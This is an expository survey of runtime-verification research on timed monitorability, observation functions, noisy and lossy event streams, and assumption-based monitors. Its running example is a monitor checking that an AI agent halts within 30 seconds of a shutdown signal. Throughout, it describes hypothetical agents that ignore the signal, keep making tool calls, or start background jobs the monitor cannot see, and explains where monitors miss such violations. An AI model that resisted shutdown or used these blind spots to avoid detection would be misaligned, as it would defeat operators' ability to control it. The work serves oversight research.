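For nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, which may have several possible next states, no algorithm can decide either form of monitorability. The proof for the strong form relies on an older result that no algorithm can decide whether a nondeterministic timed automaton A accepts every finite timed sequence. Grosen and colleagues add a new event, #, and build a rule from A. A trace without # satisfies the rule. If A accepts the sequence before the first #, anything may follow, and if A rejects it, # must recur forever. When A accepts every sequence, all traces satisfy the rule, so the verdict is true from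 the start. When A rejects some sequence, a trace that begins with that sequence followed by # satisfies the rule only if # recurs forever, which no finite prefix can settle. An algorithm that decides strong monitorability would therefore also decide whether A accepts every finite timed sequence.

Many people write timed rules in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which extends LTL with intervals such as [0,30]. The monitoring algorithm needs automata for both a rule and its negation. MITL can express both, so a program can compute the verdict on any prefix for an MITL rule. Grosen and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can decide strong monitorability when it has both automata. For now, an operator may have a working monitor but no general way to find out whether it will ever return a verdict other than "inconclusive".

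Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a test that needs only the formula. They use a stricter notion, under which a rule is violation monitorable if some monitor detects every violation. A rule in metric temporal logic, a close relative of MITL, is violation monitorable if every "until" without a time limit lies under an odd number of negations. "Eventually" counts as a form of "until", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". The unbounded halting rule is therefore `¬F(signal ∧ ¬F exit)`, where F means "eventually". The outer F lies under one negation and the inner F under two, so the rule fails the test. With the deadline, the inner F has a time limit, so only the outer F counts and the rule passes.

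### How soon a verdict can come

Even for a monitorable rule, an operator cannot tell from the verdict "inconclusive" how long to wait. Grosen and colleagues refine this verdict in their 2025 paper with two kinds of horizon.

A step-bounded horizon is a number n such that a definite verdict is possible within n further events. For the halting rule with a deadline, a false verdict takes two events if no signal has arrived yet, first a signal and then any event more than 30 seconds after it, and only one is needed once the signal has arrived. For deterministic automata, an algorithm can compute the smallest n. For nondeterministic automata, an algorithm can decide whether a false verdict is possible within n events, because there are finitely many paths of that length to check, but it cannot decide whether a true verdict is possible within n events.

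A time horizon is the minimum time before each definite verdict is possible, and an algorithm can compute it for deterministic automata. In the paper's example, b must occur between times 20 and 40. After an unrelated event at time 5.1, a true verdict is at least 14.9 time units away and a false one at least 34.9. The next table applies this to the run without an exit.

| Time (seconds) | Latest event | Verdict on the 30-second rule | Least wait for a false verdict |
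|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Tool call | Inconclusive | 30 seconds |
| 20 | Signal | Inconclusive | 30 seconds |
| 23 | Tool call | Inconclusive | 27 seconds |
| 31 | Tool call | Inconclusive | 19 seconds |
| 50 | Tool call (at 31) | Inconclusive | None: any later moment |
| 51 | Tool call (at 31) | False | Already reached |

At second 16 the wait is 30 seconds because a signal could arrive immediately. The wait for a true verdict is infinite in every row unless exit is final, in which case an exit could produce a true verdict at any moment up to second 50. For the rule without a deadline, both waits are infinite from the start if exit is not final, so the operator can switch the monitor off.

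The horizon also reduces the monitor's work. Time passing cannot by itself change the verdict until second 50 has passed, so the monitor can set a single alarm for just after second 50 and otherwise respond only to events.

### Choosing the deadline

Every run that meets the 30-second rule also meets the rule without a deadline, but an agent that exits at second 51 meets only the rule without a deadline. A false verdict on the 30-second rule therefore does not prove that the agent would never have halted. Just after second 50, the verdict is the same for an agent that needs one more second to close a file and an agent that will run for a year.

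A longer limit allows more slow exits but delays every detection. With a limit of 10 minutes instead of 30 seconds, an agent that ignores the signal can keep making tool calls until second 620 before the monitor reports anything. An operator can run several monitors at once, with limits such as 30 seconds, 5 minutes and an hour, and respond more strongly each time the agent misses one. Each verdict of false is final for its own limit, but no number of them proves a violation of the unbounded rule. Continuing to record after the first missed limit also helps. MoniTAal stops once it reaches a definite verdict, so the operator would need a separate record to learn that the exit came one second late.

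The right limit may depend on what the agent is doing when the signal arrives. Similarly, the gear controller's specification normally requires a change to or from neutral to finish within 900 time units, but allows up to 1,205 if the engine reports certain faults. A comparable rule for an agent might start the 30 seconds only when the tool call in progress returns. If the call hangs, the 30 seconds never start and the verdict stays inconclusive, so the rule also needs an outer limit counted from the signal.

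## Proofs about monitors that see only part of the run

So far, the monitor has received every event, but suppose it never receives the exit at second 44 of the example run, perhaps because the recorder dropped the event or the process ran on another machine. The agent has met the 30-second limit, but just after second 50 the monitor has the same record as it would for an agent that was still running. Returning "false" would wrongly report a violation by this agent, while returning nothing would miss real violations by others.

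### Observation functions and look-alike runs

An observation function maps each run to the record that the monitor receives. Certain facts hold at each step of the run, such as "the agent makes a tool call", and Bollig's function keeps the facts that the monitor can see and removes the rest. Two prefixes look alike if the function maps them to the same record.

In Bollig's main version, a step with no visible facts leaves a blank entry in the record. In a variant that he calls asynchronous, such a step leaves no entry. Suppose, for example, that a system sends a heartbeat at every step, and a hidden fault replaces one heartbeat. A blank entry reveals the fault. Without that entry or timestamps, the monitor receives an unbroken series of heartbeats, as it would if there were no fault.

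Ferrando uses the variant without blanks. For each monitor, his function selects the events and fields the monitor may see, translates them into its input format and drops everything else. He warns that dropping events also changes any limit counted in events. The example run breaks a two-step limit, but if the function drops the call at second 23, the exit becomes the second recorded event after the signal and the run appears to meet the limit.

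A function produces one record per run, which suits a monitor with fixed blind spots. A faulty connection can produce different records of the same run, so *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) uses relations between traces instead. Loss removes an event, reordering swaps two neighbouring events, corruption replaces one event with another, and stutter repeats an event. These changes can combine and recur any finite number of times. Much of this research aims to determine which rules are immune to a given kind of noise, and for which rules an operator can trust a monitor that receives events over a noisy connection.

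If losing finitely many events never changes whether a trace satisfies a rule, then no prefix can prove or refute the rule unless every trace satisfies it or none does. Suppose some prefix u proves such a rule. Then u followed by σ satisfies the rule for every continuation σ. Losing all of u leaves σ, so σ must satisfy the rule too. Since σ can be any trace, every trace satisfies the rule. By the same argument, if some prefix refutes the rule, no trace satisfies it. For example, finite losses never affect the rule that the agent eventually stops making tool calls for good, and no prefix can prove or refute it. Therefore, if a prefix can prove or refute a rule that some traces satisfy and others don't, that rule depends on certain events reaching the monitor.

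### The verdict as knowledge

Bollig defines the verdict as what an observer can know from the record. Let S be the set of runs that the system can produce, and let w be the record so far. A run fits w if the observation function maps its beginning to w. The verdict is

- true, if every run in S that fits w satisfies the rule
- false, if every run in S that fits w violates the rule
- inconclusive otherwise.

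Runs that fit the same record can differ in their hidden past and in their future. If the monitor sees everything and S contains every trace, only the future is uncertain, and the definition gives the same three verdicts as before. A definite verdict is again permanent, because any run that fits a record also fits every shorter record that it extends.

An operator can put assumptions about the system into S. If the assumptions are wrong, the record may fit no run in S, in which case both "true" and "false" hold trivially. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a fourth verdict for monitoring under assumptions.

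For a system with finitely many states, the monitor can compute the verdict by tracking every state the system might be in. The next table shows this for the 30-second rule when exits are final and the monitor cannot see them. The signal arrives at second 20, and this time the agent makes tool calls at seconds 31 and 55.

| Time (seconds) | New event in the record | What may be the case | Verdict |
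|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Signal | Process running | Inconclusive |
| 30 | None | Process running, or exited in time | Inconclusive |
| 31 | Tool call | Process running | Inconclusive |
| 51 | None | Deadline missed, or exited in time | Inconclusive |
| 55 | Tool call | Deadline missed | False |

Since exit is final, the call at second 31 proves that the process had not exited by then, but it could exit unseen right afterward. The call at second 55 proves that the process was still running after the deadline, so the verdict becomes false even though the monitor cannot see exits. If another program can restart the agent, the call at second 55 does not prove this, because the process may have exited at second 40 and a new one may have made the call.

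This method can need a lot of memory, since a system with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets of states to distinguish. But it uses indirect evidence well. In one of Bollig's examples, the monitor never sees errors, but every run eventually produces a recovery signal, which occurs only after an error, or a success signal, which occurs only if there is no error. Either signal shows whether an error occurs. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide, for a finite-state system and a given observation function, whether a definite verdict always remains possible.

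### When the verdict can be exact

If its assumptions are correct, a monitor that follows Bollig's definition never returns a wrong "true" or "false". It may, however, stay inconclusive where a monitor that saw everything would reach a verdict. Ferrando gives the exact condition under which a monitor with a partial view can always give the right answer. Let H be the set of prefixes that can occur in the deployment. Let b(τ) be the correct answer for the prefix τ, for instance the verdict of a monitor that sees every event. A monitor that receives only obs(τ) can give the correct answer on every prefix in H if and only if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

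`obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)`.

In words, prefixes that look alike must have the same answer. The proof has two short parts.

1. Suppose an exact monitor exists. Its answer depends only on the record, so it gives the same answer for any two prefixes that look alike. Both answers are correct, so b has the same value for both prefixes.
2. Suppose that prefixes that look alike always have the same answer. For each record, choose any prefix in H that produces it, and let the monitor return b of that prefix. The choice makes no difference, because every other prefix with this record has the same answer.

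When b gives three-valued verdicts and the condition holds, Bollig's verdict is the exact one. When the condition fails, some record fits two prefixes with different verdicts. At least one of these verdicts is "true" or "false", but the monitor has to return "inconclusive" for both prefixes.

A better algorithm cannot help, because the record lacks the necessary information. The operator has to change what the monitor receives, what it may assume or what the rule requires. Suppose the monitor cannot see exits, but the agent's process sends a heartbeat every second while it runs and every heartbeat arrives. If the process exits at second 44, the heartbeats stop, so the record differs from that of a process that keeps running. An exact monitor for the 30-second rule is then possible again.

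Whether the condition holds also depends on which verdict the monitor must reach. Ferrando notes that a monitor may be able to tell whether a run has already broken a rule without being able to tell whether the run has satisfied it. One example is the ban on tool calls more than 30 seconds after the signal, assuming that exit is final. A monitor that sees signals and calls but not exits can report every violation, but it can't confirm that an agent has complied for good, because only the exit establishes that.

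Missing fields can matter as much as missing events. In one of Ferrando's examples, a rule limits where an agent may send a report, and the monitor cannot check it if the observation function removes the destination. In another, the events carry no task identifier, so the monitor cannot distinguish approval for one task from approval for a different one. Similarly, if an operator runs two agents and the exit events don't identify the process, the monitor cannot determine which agent exited.

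A program sometimes has to act on an ambiguous record, for example when it must allow or block a request. Ferrando points out that blocking every ambiguous request stops the unsafe ones but may also block safe ones.

### The halting rule with one kind of event missing

The next two tables apply Bollig's definition to three versions of the halting rule. In each of the last three columns, the monitor misses every event of one kind and receives all the others with correct timestamps. Each cell lists the definite verdicts that can still occur. "Actions" means tool calls. In the first table, any event can follow any other, for example because another program may restart the agent.

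| Rule after a signal | Everything seen | Exit hidden | Actions hidden | Signal delivery hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit eventually | None | None | None | None |
| Exit within 30 seconds | False, just after the deadline | None | False, just after the deadline | None |
| No action after 30 seconds | False, at the first late call | False, at the first late call | None | None |

The rule without a deadline never yields a verdict, even when the monitor sees every event. Each of the other two rules can yield only one verdict, and the monitor can reach it only if it can see both the signal and the kind of event that the rule requires or forbids. An operator who can see tool calls but not exits should therefore monitor the third rule, and one who can see exits but not tool calls should monitor the second.

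If exit is final, more verdicts are possible.

| Rule after a signal | Everything seen | Exit hidden | Actions hidden | Signal delivery hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit eventually | True, at the exit | None | True, at the exit | True, at the exit |
| Exit within 30 seconds | True, at an exit in time; false, just after the deadline | False, at a late call | True, at an exit in time; false, just after the deadline | True, at an exit in the run's first 30 seconds |
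| No action after 30 seconds | True, at an exit with no late call before it; false, at the first late call | False, at the first late call | True, at an exit in time | True, at an exit with no call after the run's first 30 seconds |

Even when actions are hidden, an exit by second 50 proves that the agent made no late call, since no call can follow the exit. An exit at second 55 does not prove this, because the agent may have made a call between seconds 50 and 55.

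When signal delivery is hidden, the monitor can't return a verdict of false for any of the three rules, because the agent may never have received a signal. It can return true for the 30-second rule only if the agent exits so early that no signal could have come more than 30 seconds before. The exit at second 44 is too late, because the signal might have arrived at second 5.

The operator usually knows when it sent the signal, but the sending time doesn't show when the agent received it, or whether it did. The operator could instead write the rule so that the 30 seconds start when it sends the signal. The monitor would then have the event it needs, but an agent behind a slow connection could break the rule without having had 30 seconds to obey.

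### False alarms and missed violations

A naive monitor treats the record as the complete run, so losing an event can cause either a false alarm or a missed violation, depending on the event's role in the rule.

Suppose the monitor is checking the 30-second rule and the exit at second 44 is missing from its record. Just after second 50 it raises a false alarm, returning "false" although the agent exited in time. A monitor that follows Bollig's definition and is designed to account for missing exits returns "inconclusive" instead.

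Suppose the rule forbids tool calls more than 30 seconds after the signal, and the agent makes a call at second 60 that the monitor doesn't receive. The naive monitor keeps returning "inconclusive" and misses the violation. If the ban ends 10 minutes after the signal, the naive monitor returns "true" at second 620, which is a worse error.

Under both rules, a lost signal also leads to missed violations because the naive monitor never starts its timer. Other kinds of noise can cause missed violations or false alarms. If corruption turns a tool call into an exit, the monitor may miss a process that never stopped. If a connection without timestamps delivers the exit before the signal, the monitor will wait for an exit that has already happened and then raise a false alarm.

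### Uncertain times

A monitor may receive every event without knowing exactly when each one occurred. Grosen and colleagues therefore give each event an interval of possible times instead of a single timestamp. Their monitor returns a definite verdict only if every choice of exact times within the intervals leads to that verdict.

Suppose the agent received the signal between seconds 20 and 25, and its process exited at second 52, which was 27 to 32 seconds after the signal. The agent met the 30-second limit if the signal arrived at second 22 or later and missed it otherwise, so the verdict is inconclusive. If exit is final, the verdict will stay inconclusive, because no later event can show when the signal arrived. A more precise delivery log could settle it.

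With the same signal, an exit by second 50 would have been in time whenever the signal was delivered, and if there had been no exit by second 55, a violation would have been certain just afterwards. Only an exit between these times leaves it unclear whether the agent was in time, and this gap is as long as the uncertainty about the signal. If the exit time is also uncertain, by 3 seconds for example, the two uncertainties add up to a gap of 8 seconds.

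Slow delivery of events can delay the monitor's verdict. Suppose every event carries a correct timestamp but can take up to 3 seconds to arrive. An exit at second 50 may then arrive at second 53, so the monitor can't return "false" until just after second 53. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) also covers delays of unknown length. The monitor keeps the set of delays consistent with its record, and this set can only shrink as more events arrive. Even so, after some records no further observation can produce a definite verdict.

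### "Not observed" and "did not happen"

Ordinary LTL monitors treat a fact that is missing from the record as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which a simulated rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. The monitor cannot always tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or gamma radiation from other kinds. The rover detects a cut and gamma radiation at the first two barrels, and at the second it heads back to base. The monitor records the barrels and the return to base, but not the cuts or the radiation.

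Under one rule, the rover must not abort its mission unless it detects gamma radiation. The ordinary monitor returns "false" because the record shows a return to base without radiation. Under another rule, the rover must at some point find no cut in a barrel and go on to the next one. The monitor returns "true" because the record shows no cut in the first barrel. With the full trace, both verdicts would have been inconclusive.

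Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two markers, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither marker is present, the monitor has no information about the fact. Facts that the monitor cannot tell apart share their markers, and a shared marker appears only when all of these facts have the same value. For example, if the monitor cannot tell a cut in a barrel from a stain, neither marker appears when the barrel has a cut but no stain.

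Their monitor has six possible outputs. Besides true and false, it can return

- undefined, if the missing information rules out both other answers
- unknown but never false, if the result can only be true or undefined
- unknown but never true, if the result can only be false or undefined
- unknown, if all three results are still possible.

They prove that whenever this monitor returns "true" or "false", a monitor with full information would return the same verdict. But it can miss verdicts that Bollig's definition allows. Suppose the record shows that a process has ended but not whether it exited normally or crashed, and the rule allows either. Every run that fits the record satisfies the rule, so Bollig's verdict is "true". With markers, "exited normally" and "crashed" have different values, so neither shared marker appears and the monitor cannot return "true".

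For the halting rule, a check on the process can find that it has ended, find that it is still running, or fail. If the process can't restart after it ends, finding it running at second 51 proves that the agent missed the deadline. A monitor that records a failed check at second 51 as "running" will raise false alarms, because the failed check doesn't show whether the process has ended.

Receiving nothing can still be evidence that an event did not occur, if the monitor can assume that the event would have produced something it could observe. In one of Bollig's examples, either a fault occurs before time 1 and the monitor receives a blank event at that moment, or no fault occurs and the monitor receives nothing until after time 100. A monitor that has received nothing by time 1 can therefore conclude that there has been no fault, but it again needs a clock to do so at that time.

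### Detecting hidden faults

A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden event from what happens afterwards. Researchers in diagnosis call such an event a fault and study how long the inference takes. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay D if, D steps after any fault, the monitor can infer that a fault has occurred.

Suppose an agent may start a background job after a shutdown signal, and the monitor cannot see it start. The monitor receives a heartbeat at each step until the job starts using the network, after which it receives alerts instead. If there is no job, the heartbeats continue forever. Bollig's four example systems then correspond to four kinds of job.

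| System | What the monitor receives once the job starts | When the monitor knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two heartbeats, then alerts forever | After 2 steps |
| 2 | Heartbeats forever | Never |
| 3 | One blank entry, then heartbeats forever | Immediately |
| 4 | One or more heartbeats, then alerts forever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In system 4 the monitor discovers every job, but for any number D, in some run the discovery takes more than D steps. The agent may therefore have started a job even if a year has passed without an alert, whereas in system 1 the lack of an alert proves that the agent had started no job two steps earlier. The guarantee in system 4 has the same form as the halting rule without a deadline, with the job in place of the signal and the monitor's knowledge in place of the exit.

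Bollig proves that this holds in general. With one monitor, a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when the monitor can always confirm, on a run without faults, that no fault had occurred as of D steps earlier. Both guarantees fail when two runs look alike to the monitor until D steps after a fault in one of them, and the other has had no fault by then. The monitor then can't raise an alarm on the faulty run or give the all-clear on the other.

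An operator with a finite-state model of the system can search for such a pair of runs before deployment. The search takes polynomial time if the size of the input grows in proportion to D. If the model includes clock times, an algorithm can still decide whether the monitor will always discover a fault within D time units. But no algorithm can decide, for every timed system, whether a hidden event will stay secret on every run.

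System 4 has no limit on the delay because its description excludes any run in which the job has started and the heartbeats continue forever, but sets no deadline for them to stop. Bollig notes that if a finite-state model has no such exclusions, meaning every infinite path through it is a possible run, a guarantee of eventual detection always comes with a fixed limit. To get a limit for system 4, an operator would need a stronger assumption, such as that every job uses the network within 10 minutes.

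Several monitors that each see only part of the observations can detect every fault and still be unable to confirm that none has occurred. In another of Bollig's examples, a fault produces one sign, which reaches either of two monitors but not both, so one of them always detects the fault. Before any fault, neither monitor can rule one out, because the sign may have gone to the other. An operator who sends tool calls and network traffic to separate monitors could have the same problem unless the monitors share their records.

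### Obligations that the monitor cannot observe

Sometimes the required response happens where the monitor can't observe it. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) studies this problem in data protection. In its main example, one government agency gives another access to a citizen's record on condition that the second agency delete it within 90 days, but the first agency can't see whether the second does so.

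Hilty and colleagues classify obligations by whether the monitor can observe them and whether they have a time limit or apply indefinitely, like a ban on passing on data. They leave out obligations to do something eventually, with no deadline, because in practice people set one. An obligation counts as violated once no possible future could fulfil it, which matches a verdict of false from a monitor that sees everything. If the second agency keeps the record past day 90, it violates its obligation, but the first agency's monitor has no evidence of this.

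They propose three ways to replace an unobservable obligation with ones that the monitor can check or enforce:

- The monitor's owner reserves the right to demand evidence, for example through an audit.
- The other party has to deliver evidence, either once or regularly.
- The data stays in an environment that prevents forbidden uses.

In the example, the second agency must agree to audits and a penalty before it gets access. After 90 days, the first agency can ask an auditor to check whether the deletion happened. The auditor reports any violation a day later, and the first agency then imposes the penalty. The first agency can observe every step except the deletion. Hilty and colleagues show that the second agency will be penalised for every missed deletion if the auditor is always right and the first agency requests an audit whenever a violation has occurred. Random audits would miss some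 violations, and their success would depend on whether the risk of a penalty deters the second agency.

The same approaches could apply to an agent on a machine that its operator cannot observe. The operator could have the machine inspected just after the deadline, require the machine's owner to send an exit report within 30 seconds of the signal, or let the agent run only in an environment the operator can switch off. The exit report is a bounded obligation, and the operator can observe whether it arrives. If no report arrives, the owner has broken the reporting rule, but the agent may still have exited on time.

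## Experiments with monitors that miss events

The proofs in the last section establish when a monitor with an incomplete record can still reach a verdict, but not how often or how early it does so, or how much computing time it needs. Several research groups have measured these quantities on simulated systems. Some use assumption-based runtime verification, in which the monitor compares its record with a model of the possible runs.

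### From a model to a verdict

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti et al.) applies this method to rules with clock times. Suppose a rule requires the agent to exit within 30 seconds of a signal, and suppose that exits are final and the monitor cannot see them.

1. The operator writes the assumption as a timed automaton. For the agent, two states are enough. In the state "running", signals and tool calls can occur. An exit leads to the state "exited", where only idle steps can occur.
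2. The monitor receives its record as a list of entries. Each entry gives a kind of event, an interval of possible times and a count, which can be exact, a minimum or a maximum. For example, "one signal at second 20, any number of exits between seconds 20 and 31, one tool call at second 31" leaves it open whether an exit occurred.
3. The monitor combines the assumption with an automaton for the rule, and separately with one for the rule's negation. In each combination it tracks every state that fits the record. Because a clock can have infinitely many values, the monitor stores states in groups defined by inequalities, such as "running, 5 to 11 seconds after the signal".
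4. It checks whether any of these states can still continue into an infinite run that the combination accepts.

In the example, the tool call at second 31 rules out the state "exited". The monitor updates the stored groups with each new entry, so it never has to reread the record.

The verdicts true, false and inconclusive mean the same as in Bollig's definition, with the model as the set of possible runs. If no run in the model fits the record so far, the monitor returns the fourth verdict, "out of model".

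### When the agent acts after its exit

Now suppose the monitor can see exits. The agent receives the signal at second 20 and exits at second 44. The verdict becomes true because the operator assumed that exit is final. At second 55, the record shows another tool call by the same agent. No run in the model contains a call after an exit, so the verdict changes to "out of model".

This means that either the assumption behind the earlier verdict or the record is wrong, not that the agent broke the 30-second rule. Another program may have restarted the agent, a delegated task may still have been running, or the recorder may have attached the wrong name to an event. Cimatti and colleagues prove that a verdict of true or false can change only to "out of model", which is permanent. The operator then has to correct the assumption before the monitor can be useful again.

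*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) gives an example of the same form, in which the operator assumes an event occurs at most once, but it occurs twice.

The new verdict exposes a wrong assumption only if the record contradicts that assumption. Suppose the monitor cannot see exits, and another program restarts the agent after it exits on time. A call after the deadline is then consistent with the model, so the monitor returns "false" even though the agent obeyed.

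Tian also lets an operator reset a monitor without erasing its memory, which helps with rules that an agent can break repeatedly. In the original run, the ban on tool calls after a signal becomes false at second 23 and stays false, so the verdict cannot show the further call at second 31. Suppose the operator writes the ban as "no tool call occurs if a signal has come before" and resets the monitor after the first violation. The monitor still has the signal in memory, so it returns "false" again at second 31. A monitor restarted from scratch would have lost the signal and would not flag that call.

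### How much earlier the verdicts come

Cimatti and colleagues tested how an assumption about the time between events affects monitoring. They simulated a sequence of ten steps, each following the previous one after 50 to 100 time units. The rule required the tenth step to come within 675 time units of the first. The nine intervals add up to between 450 and 900, so the limit was the midpoint of the possible range. They monitored the rule on a thousand random runs, with and without the assumption about the intervals. The table shows how many runs first got a verdict at each step.

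| Step observed | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 1 false |
| 7 | None | 17 true, 15 false |
| 8 | None | 81 true, 90 false |
| 9 | 33 false | 165 true, 153 false |
| 10 | 457 false | 246 true, 232 false |
| No verdict by the end | 510 | None |

With the assumption, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth step in 522 runs, compared with 33 without it. At step 7, for example, the three remaining intervals together take 150 to 300 time units, so the tenth step must come in time if at most 375 units have passed since the first step, and must be late if more than 525 have passed. Without the assumption, the monitor had to wait until the limit had passed and, as with the halting rule, could never return "true".

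A monitor could use similar knowledge about shutdown. Suppose the program around an agent always takes 10 to 15 seconds to save its state before the process exits, and exit is final. If the signal arrives at second 20 and saving has not begun by second 40, the process cannot exit by the deadline at second 50, so the monitor can return "false" just after second 40. If saving begins at second 30, the monitor can return "true" immediately. If the process then hangs, a monitor that observes exits would return "out of model" just after second 45.

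### A response rule without a deadline

An assumption can even allow a monitor to give the verdict "false" for an unbounded response rule. Tian tested monitors for a catalogue of 55 common rule shapes, under the assumption that an event s happens at most twice. One of the rules requires every p to be followed eventually by s. Once s has happened twice, it cannot happen again, so any later p permanently violates the rule.

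For an agent, such an assumption could come from a quota. If a research agent must eventually follow every search with a citation, and its program allows only two calls to the citation tool, a search after the second citation makes the rule impossible to satisfy. A monitor could then report a violation without any limit on waiting time.

Eight of the rule shapes became monitorable under the assumption. Tian then generated 500 random traces of 50 states each and compared monitors with and without the assumption. The assumption produced earlier verdicts on some traces for 15 rule shapes, but on more than 50 traces for only five of them. For one of these five, a rule that requires two responses in order, the verdict came earlier on 288 traces.

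### What hidden events cost

When events are hidden, the monitor has to keep more possibilities in memory. Cimatti and colleagues measured the effect on a sequence of 100 steps in which steps 21 to 40 and 61 to 80 were hidden from the monitor. During a hidden stretch, the monitor cannot determine how many steps have happened, so it stores a separate group of states for each possible number. The time needed to compute a verdict grew linearly with the number of consecutive hidden steps and fell when a visible step eliminated most of the groups.

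The monitor took 25 microseconds per verdict on average and 116 at most. With 5,000 hidden steps in a row, the maximum was 32 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a 30-second deadline.

The size of the model was a greater problem. In another test, several jobs competed for two machines, and the monitor could detect when a job finished but not when it started. Each added job multiplied the number of possible job-state combinations.

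| Jobs | States in the model | Longest time for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 5 | 352 | 2.8 milliseconds |
| 7 | 2,368 | 38.3 milliseconds |
| 9 | 14,336 | 1,294.6 milliseconds |

An operator who modelled a dozen cooperating agents as one automaton could run into the same growth. Tian shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, so using assumptions loses part of runtime verification's advantage over proofs. For small models without clocks, a program can do most of the computation beforehand by turning the monitor into a finite state machine. Tian's generated monitors processed ten million states in about a quarter of a second.

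### A fault inferred from uncertain times

Cimatti and colleagues also tested a monitor on a rule about an event it never observes. The rule is that no fault ever occurs in a simulated conveyor belt that moves items between stations. A healthy belt takes 8 to 10 time units for each task, and a faulty one takes 7 to 9. The monitor receives each start, stop and move with a two-unit time interval instead of an exact time.

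In one example, a task starts at time 1 and stops between times 8 and 10. It therefore took 7 to 9 units, which fits both a healthy belt and a faulty one. The next task starts between times 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18. Taken alone, this second task fits a healthy belt only if it started at 10 and stopped at 18. But on a healthy belt, the first task could not have stopped before time 9, so the second could not have started before time 11 or stopped before time 19. The two tasks together therefore prove that there was a fault, although neither is enough on its own.

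In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, the monitor detected the fault after two observations. The slowest detection took 77 observations.

These simulations and Tian's random traces always satisfied the assumption that the monitor used. The measurements therefore show how much a correct assumption helps, but not how often a monitor with a slightly wrong assumption would return a wrong verdict, or how long it would take to return "out of model".

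### Monitors for lossy streams

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) starts from a description of the loss instead of a model of the system. Its loss model relates each symbol that the monitor receives to the sequences of original events that the symbol may stand for. If a recorder drops two events but counts them, the monitor receives the symbol "2", which can stand for any two events. If the recorder drops events silently, any number of dropped events may have come before each event that arrives. A loss model can also cover events with missing fields.

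The monitor tracks every state the rule could be in. For the ban on tool calls after a signal, the states are "no signal yet", "signal received" and "violated".

1. The monitor starts with "no signal yet" as the only possible state.
2. For each symbol, it finds every state that the rule could reach through some sequence of events that the symbol can stand for.
3. It reports a violation only when "violated" is the only state left.

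Suppose the record is "signal, 2, tool call". After the "2", the state is either "signal received" or "violated", depending on whether the lost events included a tool call. The visible call leads to "violated" from either state, so the monitor reports a violation. If the record is only "2, tool call", the lost events may or may not have included a signal, so the monitor reports nothing. Further calls don't change this, because they are all permitted if no signal came.

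Kushwaha and colleagues prove that this monitor never raises a false alarm and that, under the same loss model, it detects every violation that any monitor without false alarms could detect. An operator who prefers false alarms to missed violations can make the monitor report as soon as "violated" is possible. In the example, it would then raise an alarm at the "2", before any tool call appears. The method applies to rules that a finite prefix can violate, so it covers the halting rule with a step limit but not the one without a deadline.

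The experiments simulated the monitor on 26 rules for using Java's programming libraries correctly. At each event of a random trace, monitoring switched off with a probability of 10% or 30%, and stayed off for an average of three or six events. The monitor received counts of the missing events.

| | Lightest loss | Heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching off at an event | 10% | 30% |
| Average length of a gap | 3 events | 6 events |
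| Events that the monitor processed | 84.9% | 54.2% |
| Violations detected, by rule (traces of 5 to 10 events) | 60% to 95% | 15% to 71% |

The monitor raised no false alarms, as the proof guarantees. Under the heaviest event loss, it still caught at least 40% of the violations for 17 of the 26 rules. Detection rates varied widely between rules, and Kushwaha and colleagues do not identify which features of a rule cause the differences. Detection tended to improve on longer traces.

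These rates are probably too optimistic for an agent's operator in one respect. Many of the Java rules begin to apply when the program creates a certain object, and the simulation never dropped that event because monitoring is impossible without it. The shutdown signal has the same role in the halting rule, so the rates provide little evidence about a recorder that can lose that signal. The traces were also random sequences in which every event was equally likely, unlike the behaviour of a real program or agent.

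### Probabilities for the gaps

When the verdict is inconclusive, an operator may still want to know which explanation of a gap is more likely. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller and colleagues, early 2010s) introduced a way to compute this for monitors that skip events to save time. According to Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, the method uses a hidden Markov model of the program. The model has states that the monitor cannot see, a probability for each move between states, and a probability for each observation in each state.

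The standard calculation, the forward algorithm, keeps a number for every state. At each step it multiplies these numbers by the probabilities of the possible moves and adds up the products for moves that lead to the same state. It then multiplies each sum by the probability of the actual observation in that state. Stoller and colleagues extended the algorithm to calculate the probability that a run satisfies a rule when its record has gaps. Kalajdzic and colleagues later added checks of part of the program's state at the end of some gaps, which reduce the uncertainty with little overhead.

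Ancona and colleagues assign a probability to each event that can come next in a protocol. In their example, mission control sends a Mars rover a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is driving itself, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, an order to go at maximum speed with probability 0.05, an order to stop with probability 0.03 and an order to slow down with probability 0.02. If a message fails to arrive, the rover can calculate that it was most likely a ping but had a 3% chance of being an order to stop.

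The method requires each gap to stand for exactly one missing event, and the number of possible explanations can grow quickly. In a second example, one gap leaves two explanations and another raises the number to four, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. A proof of concept exists, but the paper reports no measurements of its speed or accuracy.

In the same example, a missing message is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The monitor then observes a message that the protocol allows only after A. If the agents always follow the protocol, the missing message must have been A. Ancona and colleagues still keep the value at 0.7, because the missing message may have been B and the next one a violation. The remaining 0.3 is not the probability of a violation, because the model does not include how often agents break the protocol.

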